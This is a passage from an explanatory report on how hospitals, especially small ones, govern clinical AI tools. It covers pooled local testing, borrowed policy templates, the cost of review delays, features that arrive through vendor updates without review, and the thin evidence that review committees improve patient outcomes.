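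Tracking after approval seems to be weaker still. A white paper from Duke University (2026), based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, describes gaps in how organisations track AI tools and related safety events. Published guidance has a similar gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a comparison of 25 implementation frameworks by Khan and colleagues, in which 84% of the frameworks covered planning and 60% covered evaluation. Only 52% covered clinical integration, where the Thai eye clinics had problems, and 24% covered improvement after launch.

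### What a small hospital can do

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Testing needs an analyst who can extract the data and a clinician with time to read charts, and hospitals that build models already employ such analysts. In ONC's 2024 figures, fewer than 40% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with over 80% of those in a system, so the hospitals least able to test a tool are often adopting their first one.

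A lack of patients, as well as money, limits small hospitals. A rural hospital with one sepsis case a week would need more than seven years to collect the roughly 385 cases needed to measure sensitivity precisely. Eight such hospitals using the same software and settings could together collect that many in about 48 weeks.

The pooled figure would still hide differences between the hospitals. Each would contribute about 48 cases, too few to bring its own margin of error below 14 percentage points, so a tool could fail at one site without anyone noticing. The quicker local checks need no sepsis cases. In a week or two, someone can confirm that the units match, that the inputs arrive on time and that a nurse is free to answer the alerts.

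Some groups already share this work. The Health AI Partnership supports health care organisations through a practice network. Hasan (2025), in *Bridging the AI Digital Divide*, presented its programmes to community health centres in North Carolina. The programmes include a framework of eight decision points, which starts with identifying and prioritising a problem, and a working group on what vendors should disclose. The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network, in which Duke and other academic centres work with Microsoft, aims to develop tools for applying and monitoring AI, according to *The crucial role of academic medical centers*. If a large hospital has tested the same version of a product, its results are a good starting point for a smaller hospital, if the vendor's contract allows the large hospital to share them.

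A small hospital does not have to write its own rules either. It can adapt a policy template, such as the one from Kansas, or CHAI's governance playbooks, which came out in May 2026. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) includes a checklist to use before buying, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems (those that treat many poor or uninsured patients). Borrowed policies can require more than a small hospital can manage, so it is better to cut them down to a few rules the hospital can follow. A 25-bed hospital has no use for a policy that requires monthly meetings of a 14-person committee, but its medical director, head nurse and the person who runs IT could meet for an hour before each purchase.

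The Joint Commission's certificate, launched in June 2026, might give a small hospital a target. It certifies the organisation, not its tools, so a certified hospital can still buy a bad sepsis model, and a vendor shouldn't present a customer's certificate as approval of its product.

### Delay, paperwork and features nobody proposed

Critics say that reviews keep useful tools from patients, and sometimes they must be right. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many proposals are harmful. As a simple case, let a useful tool prevent four serious injuries a month and a harmful one cause four. Without a review, it takes a year to notice the harm. A three-month review costs 12 injuries for each useful tool it holds up and saves 48 for each harmful one it stops. If p is the share of proposals that are harmful, the review does more good than harm when:

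48 × p > 12 × (1 − p)

That is true when p is above 20%. If the review takes one month, the break-even point falls to about 8%. If it takes three months and catches only half of the harmful tools, the break-even point rises to 33%. These numbers are made up, but they show that a slow review that misses harmful tools is hard to defend. Speeding up the review can matter as much as making it stricter, which is the best argument for a fast track. The calculation leaves out tools that do nothing, which may well be the most common kind and which use up money and staff attention.

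Moving the work to a national regulator wouldn't necessarily be quicker. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* argued in 2022 that regulators in the United States and Europe would struggle with the volume of such software, and that the resulting bottlenecks could stifle innovation. It suggested regulating the organisations that develop and adopt these tools for local use. That only helps if the local committee doesn't become a bottleneck too. A published deadline for a first answer, say 30 days, would let everyone see whether the committee was causing delays.

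The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because a committee can learn nothing from a complete form. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the ABCDS programme, described a better starting point in Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*. For a tool that drafts notes, her team asks, "does it actually reduce workload without introducing errors?" Answering that requires measurement. A hospital can also test its own review by keeping the predictions in each proposal and checking them later. If teams predicted ten alerts a shift and the wards got 30, the forms were not giving the committee reliable information. Another bad sign is a committee that has not changed, delayed or refused anything in two years.

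Some tools never come to a committee. Most hospitals get their models from the supplier of their record software, which can add a feature in a routine update without anyone at the hospital proposing it or filling in a form. Staff can also bypass review by building their own applications. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, calls for clear limits, accountable owners and oversight that continues after approval. Duke's registration rule formally covers these tools, but someone has to realise they exist before they can be registered.

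The IT department installs the updates, so it is in the best position to notice new predictive or generative features. It could keep each one switched off until the committee has assigned it a level of risk, and compare the list of active features with the register once a month. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends an independent record of the version in use, and a new assessment when the software, its inputs, the patients or the workflow change. Tools that predate the committee need attention too. The health system with ten deployments put its older ones through a shortened process, which seems sensible as long as the riskiest go first.

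### Does review improve patients' health?

No published study seems to have shown that this kind of review makes clinical algorithms safer or fairer. The evidence so far is about what committees do. They have stopped proposals for good reasons, found faults before launch and kept lists of the tools in use. Duke's paper on its guide argues that the process can lead to safer and fairer algorithms, and describes four technologies that went through it. Without a comparison, these examples can't show how the technologies would have turned out without review.

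There is also little evidence on the individual parts of a review. Gadhoumi and colleagues examined 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. Most reported success, but all used past data and none tested a method in live care. The search ended in November 2022, so it missed later work. Committees also have little outcome evidence to consider. Of the 34 AI devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to registered trials, only 12 had any posted results, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*.

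It would be hard to do a good study of whether these reviews work, because harm that a review prevents can't be counted. Hospitals with strong committees also tend to be richer and better staffed, so their patients might do better even without the reviews.

A more practical outcome to measure is whether approved tools meet the targets their own teams set for the pilot. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 reviewed tools and 90 unreviewed ones. One hospital launching 20 tools a year would take nine years to reach that total. A large health system could do it sooner by introducing the review at a few hospitals at a time, in random order, although it would need more tools because those at the same hospital tend to have similar results. It would also have to set the same kind of targets at the hospitals still waiting for the review. Because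 setting targets is part of the review, the study would probably understate the review's benefit.
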